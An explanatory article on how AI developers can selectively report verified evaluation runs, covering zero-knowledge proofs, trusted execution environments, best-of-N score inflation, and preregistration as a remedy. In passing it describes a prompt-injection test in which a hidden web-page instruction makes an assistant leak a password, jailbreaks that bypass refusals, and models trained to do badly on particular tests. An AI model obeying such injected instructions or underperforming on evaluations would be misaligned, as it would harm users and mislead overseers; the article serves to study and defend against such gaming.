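# Selective reporting of verified AI evaluation runs, and preregistration as a defence

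## What does a verified evaluation result prove?

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of questions or tasks, scores the answers by a fixed rule and reports a number, such as the share of exam questions it got right or the share of harmful requests it refused. Companies that develop models publish these scores to support claims about how capable or safe the models are. Many of these companies keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret, so outsiders cannot rerun the test and have to take the score on trust.

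Researchers have built ways to remove part of that trust. In a *verified run*, a signed statement from trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof binds the test, the model and the result together, so the developer can no longer invent a score. But the developer can still run the test many times and publish the run it likes best. This is *selective reporting*, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Medicine and psychology had this problem long before AI did, and one of their remedies is *preregistration*, which means filing a study's plan in a dated public record before anyone knows the results. AI evaluations might need preregistration even when every published result comes with a valid proof. Understanding why requires looking at what the proof covers, which takes a few tools from cryptography and hardware security.

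### The tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns any file, whether a one-line note or 15 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. So if a developer publishes a model's hash in March, an auditor who receives the file in June can hash it and check whether it is the same model.

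A hash hides a file only as long as nobody can guess its contents. Suppose a lab publishes the hash of a file containing only "score: 71". An outsider can hash "score: 0", "score: 1" and so on up to 100 and see which hash matches. To prevent this, the lab can add a *salt*, a long random string, to the file before hashing it and keep the salt secret, so that the outsider would have to guess the salt too.

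A salted hash can serve as a *commitment*. The lab publishes the hash on Monday and the message and salt on Friday. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that the message is the same one the lab committed to on Monday. This procedure is usually called commit-then-reveal. A commitment should be *hiding*, meaning that the published hash reveals nothing about the message before Friday, and *binding*, meaning that the lab cannot reveal a different message on Friday, such as "score: 81".

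To create a *digital signature*, the signer uses a private key to compute a string that is valid only for one exact message. Anyone can check the string with the matching public key. If a lab signs "model X scored 71%" and somebody changes the figure to 81%, the check fails. The signature shows whose key signed the sentence, but not whether the sentence is true, since a lab can sign a false score.

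It would help, then, if the signer were not the interested party. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter what is inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small shielded computer within a computer. A developer can load secret weights into a TEE in a rented data centre, and an auditor can load secret test questions. Neither can see the other's file, and the data centre's operator can't see either file.

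An *attestation* is a signed statement produced by a TEE. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the program it has loaded; this hash is the measurement. The hardware later signs the measurement, along with any data the program supplies, using a key that stays inside the hardware. For an evaluation, the attestation might contain the measurement of the testing program, the hash of the model, the hash of the questions and the score of 71%. A reader checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurement with that of the agreed testing program. Researchers sometimes break such hardware, but selective reporting would work just as well if the hardware were perfectly secure.

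A *zero-knowledge proof* does not need the hardware. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a technique by which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. For example, someone who knows the two prime factors of a huge number can prove that they know them without revealing either. In general, there is a public input x, a secret w called the *witness*, and a calculation C that equals zero only when x and w fit together. The prover shows that there is some w for which C(x, w) = 0. For a neural network, x can contain a question, the model's answer and the hash of the weights, while w is the weights themselves. Checking such a proof usually takes far less work than making it.

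### A score with a mathematical proof

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to whole benchmarks (standard test sets with scoring rules). A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages between prover and checker. In their design, the developer first converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints that all hold only if every step of the model's calculation is right. The developer then runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way, records each question with its answer, and makes a proof for each pair that weights with the hash H(W) produce this answer from this question.

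The developer can publish the resulting bundle of proofs as it stands. Anyone can then recompute the score and search the answers for things the developer didn't intend to report, such as a model doing worse on some groups of people than on others. To keep the answers private, the developer can instead make one further proof that all the others are valid and that the scoring was correct, then publish only the score, H(W) and this last proof.

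Customers can also use the published hash to check that a vendor is serving them the model it evaluated. South and colleagues worry about what they call a Volkswagen scenario, in which a vendor reports safety results for a carefully tuned model and then serves customers a different one that performs better. A customer who suspects this can challenge the vendor to prove that weights with the published hash produce a particular answer the customer received.

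The method needed so much computing time and storage that it was practical only for small models. The largest language model South and colleagues tried was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, which was tiny even then. Proving one inference took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key, while checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Each inference of a language model produces one token, roughly a word or part of a word, so a hundred-token answer would need a hundred proofs and about 77 hours of computing, though the proofs can run in parallel. South and colleagues acknowledged that the method could not yet handle frontier models.

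Newer systems can handle far larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 128,000 times as many parameters as that nanoGPT, over a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Making a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens in the same system. The proof is also not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, is for models whose weights must stay hidden. By Solberg's account, it proves inference of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, and by default each proof checks only a single token of output. Each FlashProve commitment to the weights supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design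 for commercial services, removes this limit by blinding the weights afresh for every proof.

A proof needs exact integers, but ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose last digits shift with the hardware and batch size. Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model and proves that version's computations. On a standard text, its most likely next token agrees with the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models he tested, scores on common benchmarks moved by less than two points. A developer who publishes a score verified this way has a proof about the integer model and has to argue separately that the original would do about as well.

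### A score from a sealed machine

Schnabl and colleagues' design relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) and has three protocols. It involves a developer with a secret model, an auditor with a secret test, and a user who wants to know whether the model answering now is the one that passed.

The first, preparation, is optional and exists because a TEE may be too small for the full model. The TEE boots from a public program image, generates a new key pair and issues an attestation that covers both the image and the public key. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only that TEE can open it. The TEE decrypts the model and quantizes it, rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory. It hashes both versions and signs an attestation that the small one comes from the large one. Then it encrypts the small model, returns it to the developer and shuts down.

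The audit itself opens in the same way, with a fresh TEE, new keys and an attestation that both sides can check. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the code against the model inside a sandbox, a closed-off area from which hostile code cannot tamper with the measurements. Out comes one aggregated result, which the TEE binds to the hashes of the model and the test in an attestation and publishes to a transparency log, a public append-only record. (In the pseudocode the signing step lists only the two hashes. An implementer has to follow the prose and include the result, or the score itself would go unsigned.)

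In the third protocol, inference, a TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the TEE aborts if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a bad answer can later take that attestation to a regulator.

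Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits. They compared this setup with the same quantized model on ordinary processors and the full-precision model on a GPU.

| Set-up in Schnabl and colleagues | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
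| No TEE, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No TEE, 8 cores, same hourly price as the TEE | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| No TEE, L40S GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

They put the overhead at 2.2 times the cost of processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. However, the second figure matches the ratio between the plain four-core machine ($2.61) and the GPU ($0.12), while the TEE ($5.80) costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the expense comes from running without a GPU, which the enclaves they used could not access. They guessed that a production system on GPUs with built-in TEE support might reduce the overhead to about five times.

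It has been lower than that, at least for the part that later work measured. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX, which turns an entire virtual machine into a TEE, together with an Nvidia H100 GPU in its confidential mode. Each request contains the operation to perform and a challenge value. The virtual machine loads and hashes the inputs, runs the operation on the GPU and hashes the outputs. For an evaluation, the attestation covers hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the resulting score, plus a separate attestation from the GPU.

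Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. With the whole test set in protected memory, running the exam benchmark MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with the measurements and 7.73 without, an overhead of 2.46%. When the machine read the questions from disk and hashed each one as it came in, the overhead rose to 11.24%, slightly above the reported 11%. On a longer translation test, it never exceeded 0.5%. These percentages are relative to a machine already running TDX, so they exclude the overhead of TDX itself. Even so, for models that fit on one such GPU, overhead is no longer much of a reason to leave an evaluation unattested.

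### A claim about one run

Suppose a developer publishes a score of 71% with a flawless proof. In each of these designs, the proof establishes that something exists. In Peng and colleagues' definition, a zero-knowledge proof establishes that, for the public input x, *there exists* a witness w that satisfies the relation. South and colleagues similarly write that the public has to verify that a model exists whose execution over a dataset produces the benchmark result. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, applies the same form to hardware, treating an attestation as a proof of "there exists w such that φ(x, w)", where φ is the relation that the program in the TEE has checked.

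For an evaluation with published model hash h, test T and score R, the claim is that there are weights W with H(W) = h such that running T on W gives R. The score usually also depends on a seed s, a number that fixes the random draws language models use to pick each token. The proof establishes that a particular seed gives R if the developer publishes s, but only that *some* seed does if the developer keeps s in the secret witness. An attestation adds that the run took place on a real piece of hardware, which a mathematical proof does not need, but it still covers only one run.

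Readers mostly want to know other things, such as how the model usually scores and whether any run failed. The usual score is an average over all possible seeds, and one run's score can differ from it. The same quantized Llama scored anywhere from 48.6% to 52.6% on MMLU across the three processor set-ups in the table above, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. "No run failed" is a claim about every run, so even a thousand existence claims would not prove it unless the reader also knew that there were only a thousand runs.

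Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant on a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reveal a user's password. Because of random draws, the assistant sometimes obeys and sometimes does not. The developer makes twenty attested runs. Whether the assistant leaks the password in one run or in nineteen, the developer has at least one clean run and can publish its attestation, which would look the same in either case. A reader who knows that the developer was free to repeat the test, and would have done so until a run was clean, learns almost nothing about which case is true. The attestation does rule out an assistant that leaks the password every time.

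How much selective reporting matters depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model can prove a certain hard theorem, one verified run in which it does so is nearly sufficient evidence, because the model is very unlikely to succeed by luck. Most safety claims are about what a model will not do, so one good run is very weak evidence for them, even though one bad run would be strong evidence against them. The developer has both the good and the bad runs and chooses which to report.

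Proving a result over more runs does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could prove the average score over a hundred seeds at once, which would vary much less than a single score. But the proof would still show only that one such batch exists, and the developer may have run others. The mathematical route also gives the developer a chance to choose which result to prove. South and colleagues point out that the developer can run the model on the test set and check its accuracy before generating any proof, and they recommend calibrating repeatedly on the test set at that stage. They have a legitimate reason, since converting a model for the proof can shift its outputs by a few percent, but the finished proof does not show how many attempts came before it.

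Imamura, who works at the confidential-computing company Acompany in Japan, designed an audit system for buyers of secret software, who can otherwise confirm only that a program with a certain hash is running. A TEE examines the secret item and signs a certificate containing its hash, the audit settings in readable form and the verdict. The item may be source code or a language model's weights. For weights, the verdict could be a score for resistance to malicious prompts. His prototype only runs Bandit, a security scanner, on Python code. Under the heading "Selective disclosure", he warns that the developer "may run many audits and disclose only favourable ones". In his reading, a verdict shows what one audit produced under one configuration, but not whether another audit failed.

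He proposes that the relying party, meaning whoever will act on the certificate, prescribe the audit configuration in advance. A hospital buying a model would name the benchmark and its version, the prompts and the scoring rule, and reject any certificate with other settings. This check is easy to automate because the signed certificate lists the settings in plain form. The developer could then no longer try ten benchmarks and show only the best one.

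That is close to a full solution for the scanner in his prototype. The same scanner with the same rules should find the same faults in the same file every time, so a developer gains nothing by repeating the audit. But a language model that samples its tokens at random can get a different verdict on each run under identical settings, and the hospital would see only the certificate the developer chose to send. The certificates also lack a nonce, a fresh random value that the checking party supplies so that an old answer cannot pass for a new one. Imamura omits it deliberately because he wants one certificate to serve for many later deployments. The challenge value in *PAL\*M* serves as a nonce and can show that an attestation answers a particular request, but not how many requests there were.

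## What can a developer select when every published proof is true?

A developer that cannot invent a score can still choose which scores others see. In the protocol of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the machine returns each signed attestation to whoever requested the run, and the requester passes it on to the outsider checking it. A developer that requests its own runs can therefore withhold any valid attestation it dislikes without anyone else knowing it exists.

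Besides discarding runs, a developer can choose the prompt, the questions, the model version or the scoring rule after finding out which choice gives the result it wants. It can find this out in a *rehearsal*, a private run outside the attested system, and then make a single attested run with that choice, which may leave no unwanted attestation to hide.

### What selection is not

The checks that Imamura describes catch two kinds of forgery. If a developer changes a signed score, the signature becomes invalid. If it attaches one program's certificate to another program, the verifier finds that the certificate's hashes don't match the measurement of the running program. A selected result passes these checks because its signature is real and its hashes match.

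Selection also differs from serving customers a model other than the one tested. A published commitment to the weights guards against this, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026). But it doesn't prevent a developer from auditing the same weights thirty times and publishing only the audit they passed.

Training on the test is harder to tell apart from selection, since both can produce a score that overstates how good the model is, but only training changes the model. Luck and colleagues built models that could score over 99% on a known audit set and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Publishing every run would often reveal selection, but it would reveal nothing wrong with such a model, which passes every time. A developer could also train a model to do badly on particular tests, which is one reason *Flexible Hardware-Enabled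 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives for keeping test content secret from developers.

### What the developer can choose

How much an outsider could detect depends on what the hardware signs. Chantasantitam and colleagues' evaluation attestation has no separate entries for the prompt wording, sampling settings, seed or number of attempts, so it covers them only if they are part of the test file or the measured program. An outsider can see more of these choices in the readable settings of Imamura's certificate, but only for the runs the developer shows.

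The seed is the easiest thing to vary. A developer can make ten attested runs, each with a different seed, and publish only the best. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this *seed hacking* and simulates a researcher who makes ten runs and reports the top three. If the attestation includes the seed, a reader learns that the published run used seed 7, but not whether the developer tried other seeds. Schnabl and colleagues list 1337 as the seed for all their tests. That number is an old programmers' joke, which makes it easier to believe that nobody searched for it. Their MMLU scores still varied between processor set-ups, so a developer held to one seed might get a different score by changing the number of processor cores.

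A developer has more room to select among prompts, settings and versions of the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further attempts. Schnabl and colleagues chose their sampling settings by experimenting locally, and they note that such choices can affect benchmark scores. Their MMLU prompt includes an instruction, in capitals, to answer with a single letter. They were only showing that their system works, but a developer could try thirty wordings in private and attest only the one that scored best. The attestation would include a hash of the test code, so a reader who had that code could see the winning prompt but not the other twenty-nine. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor supplies the code, so the developer doesn't choose the wording of the prompt.

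A developer can also choose which questions or cases count. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs with which a bank can show examiners that its lending model is fair. The bank proves the gap between two groups' approval rates without revealing the model or its customers' records. The demonstration used US mortgage applications from 2022 and proved the gap on 32,768 of 409,905 usable rows. If a bank could choose those rows, it could choose ones with a small gap, and all its proofs would still be valid. Uddin and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in their own protocol. They propose that the bank commit to the full dataset and that a number outside its control determine the sample, but they have not yet built the part that would draw that number from a public source.

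Questions can also be left out without anyone picking them. Schnabl and colleagues skipped every prompt too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A developer that sets the window therefore also determines which questions are scored. The attestation would still carry the hash of the full test set, so a reader would have to inspect the code, or see a count of scored questions, to learn that the score covers only part of the set.

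A developer can choose which benchmarks to report. It might run ten tests of resistance to malicious prompts and publish the three with the best results, each with an attestation that correctly identifies the test. A reader will notice a missing benchmark only if everybody reports it or the reader asked for it beforehand. A developer can also alter a benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark, into open-ended ones for its o3 model. OpenAI said it did this to make the test harder and more realistic. An attestation would expose such a change because the altered file has a different hash, but a reader would need the file to see what changed.

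A developer can also choose which version of a model to report. Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at different points in training, and make variants by further training or by rounding the weights. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite the 27 variants of Llama 4 that Meta tested on one leaderboard before releasing the best. In an example with attestations, Schnabl and colleagues compared three roundings of the same Llama model. The 2-bit version gave toxic answers to 10 of 500 prompts, the 8-bit version to 11 and the 4-bit version to 12. Under their preparation protocol, a developer that means to deploy the full model could make all three rounded versions and link only the 2-bit one to it. The hash would identify the 2-bit version but reveal nothing about the other two. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for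 reporting evaluations, therefore includes a question about whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions and did not report it.

Some kinds of selection need only one run. On MMLU, Schnabl and colleagues' model in the enclave got 51.4% of 500 questions right, or 57.4% excluding answers that their program could not parse. The two figures imply about 52 such answers. Both scores are true, and a developer could attest either. The scoring rule is part of the test code, so its hash is in the attestation, but a reader who sees only one total cannot work out the other. South and colleagues' option of publishing every answer with its proof would let the reader calculate both. The same problem arises with *graders*, the people or programs that mark open-ended answers, because a developer can try several and keep the most generous.

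Finally, a developer can choose when to stop testing. It might add questions in batches of a hundred and stop as soon as the average score passes 80%. The hash of the final test set would still be correct, and nothing in the attestation would show that the developer had planned to ask more.

A developer might also stop a run that is going badly. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE publishes the score and the final attestation only at the end, and whoever controls the machine can cut its power before then. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model, like that of Chantasantitam and colleagues, excludes denial of service, which covers this kind of interruption. A new enclave keeps no record of earlier ones, so it cannot count the failed attempts. An aborted run might leave the opening attestation, but that contains only a key and the measurement of the program, so it would not show which model was being tested.

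Encryption hides the questions and answers during the run, but the operator can still see how long it takes. In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, refusals were short, while other answers could run to 256 tokens. At the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second, a full-length answer would take over two minutes and a refusal a few seconds. An operator might guess from a slow run that the model was refusing less often than hoped, and stop the run early.

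### Repairs and reruns

Most developers who discard a run do so for ordinary reasons, such as a server crash, a scaffold that cuts off half the instructions, or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Publishing the broken run's score as if it measured the model would mislead readers, so the developer fixes the fault and reruns the test.

Uddin and colleagues had to make such a repair. Some of their mortgage records contained a placeholder code that the software read as a real, extreme value. This error disrupted the proofs and distorted the fairness gap they were trying to measure. They traced the cause, wrote a rule for cleaning the data, and published the rule with a commitment to it. Someone who saw only the final proofs could not tell a bank that cleaned its data for this reason from one that removed inconvenient customers.

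Repairing an error differs from dropping a run for its low score because the reason for the repair does not depend on the result. A placeholder code is an error whether the fairness gap turns out large or small, and the cleaning rule applies to every record that contains one. But genuine repairs can also bias a result if a developer searches for bugs only when a score disappoints it. Every bug it fixes may be real, but the bugs that raised its score will remain. An evaluation plan can reduce this problem by stating in advance which failures justify a rerun.

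### Which score is favourable?

A developer that wants a high score can publish only the best of several attested runs. Suppose a company wants to advertise that its model is good at fixing software bugs, and its five attested runs of one benchmark score 68%, 70%, 71%, 72% and 74%. The company gains most by publishing the 74%, although the average is 71%. A buyer who wants to know how the model usually performs needs the average, and a buyer who needs to avoid unusually poor results may care more about the 68%.

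The incentive reverses when the company wants to show that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer system. The company now benefits from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to test the model badly. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Suppose the model breaks in on 1% of attempts with a bare prompt and on 10% with a good scaffold. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

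| Set-up | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 1% | 18% |
| Good scaffold | 10% | 88% |

A company that makes one attempt with a bare prompt will get a clean result 99 times out of 100. It can attest that run and publish a complete record, because there are no other runs to hide. Weak elicitation is still selection, since the company chose the set-up least likely to reveal the ability being tested, but a log of every run would not show it. The same is true of a scaffold bug that cuts off half the instructions, which a company hoping for a low score has little reason to look for.

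An attacker can use the good scaffold and keep trying, and may need to succeed only once. Reporting the best of many attempts is therefore the cautious choice for this kind of claim, though it would be misleading in an advertisement for the model's coding skills. The best result doesn't show typical performance, so readers also need the average and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report all three.

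Low scores are hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to mislead. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, the testers elicited it poorly or the model's safeguards interfered. Some developers report dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards already in place. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on a biology test, and an attestation of that score would be accurate. But the model would still have the knowledge if someone later found a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the refusals. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that readers may need more detail about elicitation to judge how far a score falls below the model's actual ability.

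Imamura makes a similar point about fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs. A clean verdict means only that no failure appeared during the stated campaign. His certificate can include the size of that campaign, and an AI evaluation could likewise include the scaffold and the number of attempts. A reader could then see that the company tried once with a bare prompt, but would still have to know that a better scaffold was available.

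The set-up that gives the best result can differ between two tests of the same model. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the eight-core set-up without a TEE had the lowest MMLU accuracy of the three processor set-ups, but also the lowest rate of toxic answers, at 1.7%. The four-core set-up without a TEE had the highest accuracy and a toxicity rate of 2.0%. If these had been attested runs, a developer could have published the four-core accuracy alongside the eight-core toxicity rate, and both figures would have been true even though no single set-up produced both.

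### Why readers cannot count the hidden runs

People often use these results to make decisions that are hard to reverse. Bank examiners use test evidence to decide whether a lending model may stay in use. Governments and outside experts use dangerous-capability results to judge how much caution a model calls for, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably recall a model once its weights are public. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), overestimating what AI can do leads to hasty deployment and misplaced reliance, while underestimating it leads to complacency and too little spending on safety.

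Developers have a commercial incentive to report favourable runs. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Selection in AI testing can be less deliberate. Teams often write their reports under tight commercial deadlines, and a team with one good run and a launch days away may not ask whether the run was typical.

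Computing time does little to limit the number of runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about eight minutes for an attested run of MMLU on an 8-billion-parameter model, so one machine could produce about 180 such runs a day. Tests of large models on long tasks take far more computing time, but a developer can do trial runs on a sample of the tasks first.

Readers can't infer the number of runs from the score itself either. A published 74% could come from the only run of a model that usually scores 74%, or from the best of many runs of a model that usually scores 71%. Yang and Chen study a version of this problem in which a provider tests several variants in private and submits the best to a leaderboard. How much the submitted score exaggerates depends on how many variants there were and how closely their scores move together, neither of which outsiders know. When the variants are nearly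 identical, picking the best one raises the score very little.

Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a claimed lead could withstand, given an assumption about how similar the variants are. In one of their examples, the claim holds for up to 17 variants if the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56. They do not estimate how many variants the provider tried, so a reader still would not know whether the number was within that limit. The calculation also assumes that the set of variants was fixed from the start, so it does not cover a developer that keeps adjusting its model in response to benchmark scores.

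## How far can selection move a score?

A developer that reruns one test and publishes only the best run will usually gain a few points, but choosing among prompts, scaffolds or scoring rules can sometimes add tens of points. The gain from reruns is easier to calculate.

### The best of N runs

Suppose a developer makes N independent runs whose scores follow a bell curve around the model's average. Their standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run lands from that average. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one run scores below the average plus x standard deviations, which is listed in tables of the normal distribution. The best run falls below that point only if all N runs do, which has probability Φ(x)ᴺ. With ten runs, this probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which makes x about 1.50. So half the time, the best of ten runs beats the average by more than about 1.5 standard deviations.

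The expected lead is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the best run is occasionally very good. It is the mean of the distribution with cumulative function Φ(x)ᴺ, which a computer can calculate for any N.

To turn this into points, we need s. If a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly, then s = √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 questions and a true average of 70%, s is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 points.

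| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Expected best score when the true average is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.6% |

Choosing the best of ten runs adds about 3.2 points to the score and choosing the best of a hundred adds about 5.1, so later runs add much less than early ones. The worst of ten runs, which a company would publish if it wanted a low score, would average about 66.8%. Selection has less effect on a longer test. With 10,000 questions, s falls to 0.46 points and choosing the best of a hundred runs adds only about 1.1.

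### When the questions stay the same

The figure of 2.05 points assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, or that each run uses 500 new questions from a large pool. On a fixed test, a model usually gets many questions right every time and some wrong every time. Those questions add nothing to the variation between runs. If the model's chance on question i is pᵢ and its answers to different questions are independent, then

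s = √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

Suppose the model always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average is still 70%, but s is now √(100 × 0.25)/500, which is 1 point. The best of ten runs would average about 71.5%, and the best of a hundred about 72.5%. If the model answered every question the same way each time, rerunning the test would not raise the developer's best score.

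Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. *Prediction variance* comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data variance* comes from some questions being harder than others, so that a different sample of questions would give a different score. In the example above, the total variance per question is 0.21, made up of 0.05 prediction variance and 0.16 data variance. A developer that reruns a fixed test can select only on the prediction variance, but if it can draw new questions for each run, it can select on the total, which brings s back to 2.05 points. Wang also warns against treating a small spread between reruns as a sign that the score is accurate, since the spread doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

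Real agents vary by about as much as these formulas suggest. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and ran each combination ten times. The scores within a combination spanned between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Five of the combinations are enough to check the best-of-ten rule:

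| Model, scaffold and temperature in Bjarnason and colleagues | Average | s | Best of ten | Actual lead | 1.54 × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 65.0% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 32.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 21.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 26.4% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
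| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 25.2% | 2.9 | 2.8 |

If every task had been equally hard, s would have been between 1.8 and 2.2 points in these five cases. It was lower in all of them, as the formula for a fixed test predicts, though only slightly for Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The median s across all the combinations was 1.5 points, so picking the best of ten runs would typically add about 2.3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim progress based on improvements of 2 to 3 points.

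Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to always pick its most likely token, because floating-point rounding can change which token that is. An agent's later steps then build on the changed token. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased the next sentence differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task. Requiring temperature 0 would therefore not stop a developer from rerunning a test until it got a result it liked.

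Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between their three MMLU scores (51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on 500 questions) to random sampling, but something else, such as rounding that depends on the number of cores, may have contributed. If every answer had been a coin flip, three runs would have spread over about 3.8 points on average, close to the observed 4.0. But three runs would rarely spread that far if the model answered most questions the same way each time. Whatever the cause, a developer who published only the best of the three runs would report a score 1.7 points above their average.

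Scores on short tests can vary much more. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same eight programming contests and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, 1503 and 1483, so its best run was 226 points above its average. Kimi K2's three ratings were within 29 points of each other. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tried 16 random seeds per model and found that, on some benchmarks, a small model with a lucky seed could match or beat a larger one. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), models' scores over 30 runs overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse their ranking.

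Averaging many answers to each question makes the variation much smaller. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question, and the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.2 points, even on a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. With one answer per question, it could have been over 8 points. Averaging k answers divides s by √k, so 32 answers cut the gain from picking the best seed by a factor of about 5.7. The developer also has to pay for 32 times as many answers in each extra batch.

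A developer could gain far more by choosing the best attempt at each question than by choosing the best whole run. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Picking the best of five whole runs would have added about 1.7 points, while picking the best attempt at each task would have added 18.5. A developer could do this if it proved each answer separately, as in South and colleagues' design, and could choose the seed for each one. The bundle would contain one valid proof per question, just as it would after a single honest run.

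### Getting past a pass mark

A difference of a few points matters more when a rule turns the score into a pass or a fail. Suppose a regulator lets a company release an assistant if it fails at most 4 of 100 fresh trials, with a failure being something such as obeying a hidden instruction to leak a password. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of passing one run is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(100, k) qᵏ(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail.

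An assistant that fails 2% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing a run, while one that fails 8% of the time, twice the permitted rate, has about a 9% chance. The rule separates them fairly well if each gets only one run. If the second assistant gets N independent runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 − (1 − 0.09)ᴺ.

| True failure rate | Passes one run | Passes at least one of 10 | Passes at least one of 50 |
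|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8% | 9% | 61% | 99% |
| 15% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |

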